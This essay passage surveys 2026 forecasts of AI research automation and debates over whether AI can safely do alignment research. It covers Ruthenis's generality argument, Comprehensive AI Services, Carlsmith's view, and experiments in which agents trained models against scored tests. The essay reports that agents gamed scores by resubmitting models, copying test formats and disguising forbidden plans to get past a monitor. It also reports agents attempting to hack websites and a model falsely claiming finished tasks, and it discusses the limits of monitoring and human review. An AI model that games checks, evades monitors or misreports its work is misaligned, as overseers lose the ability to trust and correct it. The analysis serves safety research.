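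The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, nevertheless forecasts very rapid change. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

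The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The forecasts differ by many years, though they aren't of exactly the same event. They still overlap more than the dates suggest, because a 20 percent chance within about two years is substantial.

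Whether progress accelerates like this depends on how quickly research gets harder. If the first step takes a year and each step doubles the speed of research, the second takes six months and the third takes three. But if each step also requires twice as much research as the last, every step still takes a year. Evidence that AI speeds up a laboratory today helps estimate the gain in speed, but provides little information about how quickly research gets harder. Calling 2027 a probable date therefore seems overconfident, though OpenAI's figures are improving so rapidly that it is hard to rule out.

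Both forecasts treat automating AI research as a possible route to AGI. If the sufficiency claim were true, automating AI research would already mean achieving AGI, because a system able to do expert research could do everything else. The AI Futures Project gives a more plausible account, in which automated researchers can still lack some abilities and may then build systems that have them.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

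In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. The growing backlogs in Codreanu and colleagues' survey fit that last point well.

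There is good evidence that the gap exists. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures with the help of a proof assistant, but METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that takes at least two measurements of each kind of task. ASI-Bench tested older and newer models from four families on the same projects, which allows a rough comparison. The table uses Zhou and colleagues' scores with full instructions (B1) and with only the goal and data (B3).

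| Older and newer model | Full instructions | Goal and data only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol (both xhigh) | 57.6 → 62.8 | 29.3 → 40.9 | 28.3 → 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 52.5 → 72.3 | 31.7 → 40.7 | 20.8 → 31.6 |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 30.3 → 33.1 | 23.7 → 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 → Kimi K3 (both in Claude Code) | 44.4 → 55.8 | 19.8 → 27.8 | 24.7 → 28.0 |

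The difference grew in three families and shrank in the fourth. However, without instructions, all the newer models also did better, and Kimi K3 kept a larger share of its guided score than its predecessor did. Opus 5 had only one run, and repeated runs of other models sometimes varied by five points or more. These results fit a growing difference slightly better than a shrinking one, but they can't establish either.

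They are also an imperfect test of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view, since every ASI-Bench project has a right answer that a program can score, although the agent can't see it while working. In Lean, a model can check every attempt at a proof. In the pattern project, the best it can do is withhold the last few snapshots from its simulation and check whether the simulation predicts them. Many scientific tasks lie between these cases and fully open-ended ones.

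How easily a task can be checked isn't the only thing that affects how well agents do it, either. OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that run finished models, although code is usually easier to test than a judgment about whether a run is going well. If Anthropic's account of the enzyme search is right, an agent also made at least one good open-ended judgment about what was interesting.

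The boundary also moves when people build new checkers. Zhou and colleagues spent more than 31,000 hours producing 60 projects that a program can score, or over 500 hours for each. Companies can train their models on projects like these, which turns some open-ended research into tasks a model can practice. They have a strong reason to pay for this when it makes their models better at coding or drug design. It is much harder to build a checker for whether a model would behave well when nobody is watching, because nobody has the right answers to score the model against.

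## Research on making AI safe

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including when nobody is watching. Leading AI companies plan to have AI do much of it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed first building a "minimum viable product", an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help people align its more capable successors. OpenAI hoped such a system could be too narrow to be dangerous.

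A need for AGI would only have delayed good translations, but in alignment research it would mean that AI can't help until the kind of system the research was supposed to make safe already exists. Critics of using AI for alignment research therefore argue that a system narrow enough to be safe is too narrow to help, and that a system able to help must already be aligned.

One critic of OpenAI's plan defended the first half of their argument by pointing out that people had called much easier problems AGI-complete, such as full self-driving and detecting objects in images. That is weak support, because narrow neural networks now detect objects very well and Waymo runs a driverless taxi service within limits. The critic also offered to bet that AI would not spend more than three months able to contribute as much to alignment research as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but unable to drive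 from New York to San Francisco without help. They reasoned that a well-trained chimpanzee might have one chance in a thousand of making the drive and none of writing the book. But AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no chimpanzee could have done, in the same month that Waymo suspended its freeway rides.

### Generality as all or nothing

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis gave a more detailed argument for the dilemma. It goes roughly as follows.

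1. Some abilities are all or nothing. A computing system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can do any calculation that any computer can do. A system that falls just short can't.
2. Human thought has a similar property. People can form a mental model of anything that mathematics can describe, and can bundle its parts into new concepts. A series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a crowd of traders becomes a market.
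3. Anything that acts in a world larger than its own mind needs this ability, because it can't know in advance which concepts it will need.
4. Language models lack this ability. They apply concepts from their training but can't create new ones.
5. Original research takes new concepts, so only a system with general intelligence can advance a field. Such a system can also invent ways to deceive people, because the same ability works on any subject.

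Ruthenis concluded that automated alignment research would produce either nothing new or a threat to human survival.

An example with an invented variable supports the fourth step. If someone tells a language model that vulpnftj equals −1 and asks for vulpnftj + 3, the model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis suggested that the model has a template for arithmetic, with slots for a variable's name and value, and fills them in. On this view, the model is learning in a sense, but it can only fill templates that were built during training. There would also be more abstract templates for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general, and others for philosophy or literary criticism. Asked to discuss the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, a model would combine a template for philosophy with what it knows about the 13th century.

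The analogy between general intelligence and Turing-completeness supports less than it seems to. A commenter pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110 meets it, though it only updates a row of black and white cells based on each cell and its two neighbors. If general intelligence is similar, some neural networks may have had it in 1995 without being useful or dangerous. Ruthenis replied that a mind also needs a critical mass of concepts and rules of thumb. But a system can accumulate those gradually, so this reply removes much of the analogy's appeal.

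Turing-completeness also concerns what a system could calculate given enough time, but researchers have limited time. Rule 110 can compute anything a laptop can, but far too slowly to be practical. A brain isn't Turing-complete on its own because its memory is finite, so Ruthenis allows people a pen and paper. A language model that can write notes and run programs would qualify on the same terms.

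Another commenter suggested a better mathematical analogy, in which each idea a system has leads to *r* further ideas on average. Counting itself, one idea leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) ideas. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when *r* reaches 1. There is a real threshold at 1, but a system at 0.9 is already five times as productive as a system at 0.5. An AI could therefore be a great help with research while still below the threshold.

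Ruthenis argued that human thought has no limits of this kind, citing as evidence that people can always work out why an animal's behavior succeeds. If our understanding were limited, we would see octopuses benefit from behavior we could never explain. This is suggestive, but a pattern too complex for people to understand might look like noise.

The claim about templates is hard to test. Ruthenis conceded that a system with enough templates, at a high enough level of abstraction, would have general intelligence. A model that had learned a hundred board games might play the next one well without creating any concepts. Ruthenis also considered giving an AI everything known up to some date and asking it for later discoveries. Combining known ideas may be enough if the gap between the cutoff and the discoveries is short, but most people would also fail if it ran from 1940 to 2020.

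In 2023 Ruthenis could still say that language models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs, but by the end of 2026 that was no longer true. If the models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis have general intelligence, then acquiring it did not make them suddenly better at everything, contrary to Ruthenis's prediction. If they lack it and only recombined existing concepts, as some mathematicians think, then systems without general intelligence can advance research. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had already observed that several of AI's "grand challenges", such as chess, were solved by systems far less general than people expected.

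Ruthenis's theory also allows that a general-intelligence component might form inside a model but have little influence at first, with the jump in ability coming later. Nobody can rule this out. But the results so far are what we would expect if generality came in degrees, and they don't support a theory that predicts the same results until the jump.

Danger seems to come in degrees too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, notes that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The first half of the dilemma is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that falls well short of AGI can still be unsafe, just as it can still be useful.

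### Many services instead of one agent

A large collection of narrow systems might be able to do alignment research even if no single one could. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this model *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS).

Drexler argues in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". He says automating those tasks speeds up the development of more AI systems, until there is one for nearly everything people want done. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each of these systems, or services, delivers a bounded result for a specific task, using bounded resources and time.

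Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from flattering users. One service searches the literature, another proposes training methods, a third writes the code and a fourth scores the results. Each stops when it has finished. If the project later needs a system that recognizes flattery in Thai, a service that develops other services builds one. The general ability is in this development process, so in Drexler's phrase the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) "does the work of" the G in AGI. At the 2018 EA Global conference, Drexler described agents as useful products of such a technology but not central to it.

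If this works, it avoids the dilemma, because the collection is broad enough to do research but no part of it needs its own long-term goals. But some parts may be hard to keep narrow. One critic gave the example of a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss a new kind of consequence. A system that reasoned broadly enough to notice such a consequence could probably replace many of the other services.

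Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, was skeptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo objected that the more powerful each service becomes, the harder it is to make sure it is safe. Other critics doubted that people would stop at services. They argued that someone who wants to make money with as little supervision as possible has a good reason to want an agent with open-ended goals, and could build one from the available services.

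AI systems that are safe individually may also be unsafe when combined. Anthropic studied teams of AI agents working toward a common goal and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. Something similar happens in companies when each department does its job properly but nobody is responsible for the overall effect.

Drexler later wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his model still described AI development well. He is partly right, because developers do divide research into bounded jobs for different agents. But these agents usually run on the same few general models, so general systems are doing the narrow jobs. Dividing the work this way helps people check it at each stage, but provides much less assurance that a system couldn't do anything beyond its job.

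### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), looks for a way out of the dilemma. He wants AI that matches the best human alignment researchers but is far less capable than a superintelligence. He argues that aligning such a system should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and that people might manage it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly. They could also keep checking its work, so they wouldn't have to trust it with everything from the start.

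How well they could check depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three.

- In some work there is a number to improve, such as how often a model gives in when a user insists on something false.
- In normal science, people judge an interpretation by whether it fits the data and what further experiments show. Much of the work on what happens inside neural networks is like this. Carlsmith calls alignment work of this kind *empirical*.
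- In *conceptual* research, people can do little except think and argue. Examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and judging whether a safety plan would work for a kind of AI that nobody has built.

The distinction is about how people can evaluate the research, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity required a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because others could test its predictions.

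Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging normal science and companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. People have a much worse record of judging philosophy. He therefore proposes automating empirical work first and using a great deal of it to improve how conceptual work is judged. For instance, automated researchers could test whether people reach better conclusions after hearing two AI systems debate a question.

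A commenter objected that even normal science depends on conceptual judgment, because someone has to know what an experiment measures. When the commenter looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments wouldn't have resolved the conflict, since both numbers were probably reproducible. The likely explanation was that the shorter time measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells, and the researchers had assumed that it left by reabsorption when most of it drifted away. Anyone who relied only on measurements might have attributed the discrepancy to the messiness of biology and looked no further.

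Carlsmith agreed that such thoughts are essential but replied that biologists can test the explanation once an AI suggests it. The commenter answered that this works only when the AI finds a problem. If it reads a paper and reports that nothing is missing, nobody can easily verify that. In Sun and colleagues' study, the system that overlooked 1,280 failed attempts by a robot made this kind of mistake.

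Carlsmith is right that research can be evaluated even when it involves conceptual thinking, but the commenter is also right that evaluating individual suggestions isn't enough. Carlsmith added that the difficulty affects every science, so companies have good reasons to work on it. That is somewhat reassuring, but biologists can usually correct a mistake they discover late, and AI safety researchers may not be able to.

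*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also argues against drawing too sharp a line between safety research and other fields. It acknowledges, though, that safety research may be harder to automate than work on making AI more capable, because nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligence and because alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs. A company that misjudges a method for improving a model's programming ability will see disappointing scores or sales and can try again, but it might not get another chance if it misjudges whether a very powerful model is safe.

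### Two experiments with automated researchers

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators tested AI on alignment problems where solutions can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles the problem people face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

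The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a training method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher judges 60 percent of cases correctly, and the strong student would reach 80 percent if it trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 75 percent after training on the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, the method has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap.

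Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 0.23 on a task of judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, choosing their own experiments and sharing results and code on a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97. The project used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

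Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, outside the original experiment, the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. Nobody has reported testing the best method at that scale.

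The agents also found ways to avoid the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries. An agent trying to understand weak teachers would have known that these tricks were useless for that purpose, so ruling them out still depended on people who knew why they had set the task.

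Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce, including deception, flattery, power seeking and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and describe it in a short paper. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent would train a small model for about half an hour.

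A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 60 to 80 percent counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the *n* test scores, which is the *n*th root of their product. A zero on any test therefore made the overall score zero, which prevented agents from doing well by neglecting one of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

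The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

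The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person submitted a proposal without seeing any results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. If 150 people had each guessed a method, or one person had tried 150 in turn, the best would also have looked good. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company can afford the agents' extra attempts. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste.

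The agents mostly relied on human ideas. On the flattery problem, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which built on an earlier human technique. Without the initial literature survey, their score on this problem fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though Chen and colleagues ran that comparison only once. This reliance on human ideas fits Ruthenis's description of language models and the similar argument about concept creation in mathematics. The results also show how much useful alignment work such a system can do.

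Chen and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best-scoring method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet had been optimizing for the same audit, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

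A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. So the agents did useful alignment research without being perfectly aligned, because people and other programs could catch at least some of their cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection might succeed.

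### Errors that nobody notices

The experiments worked because people had already turned the goal into tests. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about research that has no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating this research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal.

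Some research on making AI safe involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. People can reliably recognize a bus in a picture, even though the task is hard to reduce to rules. It is much harder to decide how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behavior in the world. If people often reward wrong answers to such questions, training an AI on their judgments will teach it to give wrong answers that people like.

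Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can also produce far more work than people can review carefully, and one day they may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

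Even sound studies can also provide less evidence together than they appear to. Suppose a company thinks its next model is as likely as not to be scheming. It then gets ten studies, each of which doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same uncertain theory of how language models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one study. The odds are then about 2 to 1, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the model is scheming. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same training.

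Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to train AI on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But this can't make the AI's judgment better than the tests, and people would still need a way to tell whether the skill had carried over. The other is to break a hard question into parts that people can evaluate, for example through a debate between two AI systems. But some parts will still be matters of judgment, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

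The paper doesn't measure how often such errors occur, and its evidence from current models comes mainly from errors that people caught. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29 percent of samples. The argument about correlated studies is still convincing, since it also applies to human research. It also identifies a danger that the original dilemma leaves out. An AI researcher could be capable enough to help and have no wish to deceive anyone, but still lead people to a disastrous conclusion.

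### Human review

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and therefore more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

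Human review is one place where capacity is limited. According to figures from Anthropic collected by Pistillo and colleagues, the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. If they chose records at random, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a problem that appeared in 200 of that week's flagged records. In practice, AI systems filter and summarize the records first, so the chance depends on how well those systems recognize what matters. A smarter AI could improve the filter, but people would still need a way to find out what it was missing.

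The position paper is probably right that institutions are a serious constraint, but intelligence could be one too. Hiring a hundred more reviewers wouldn't help a company if none of them could tell whether a safety argument was sound.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model. According to the report, AI companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 agents will be able to develop their successors without human involvement. Carlsmith points out that a company could automate alignment research and still keep people in a position to stop it. But Claude's sessions at Anthropic already spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. The faster the agents work, the more work each human check delays,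 and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to drop the checks before anyone has shown that they are unnecessary.
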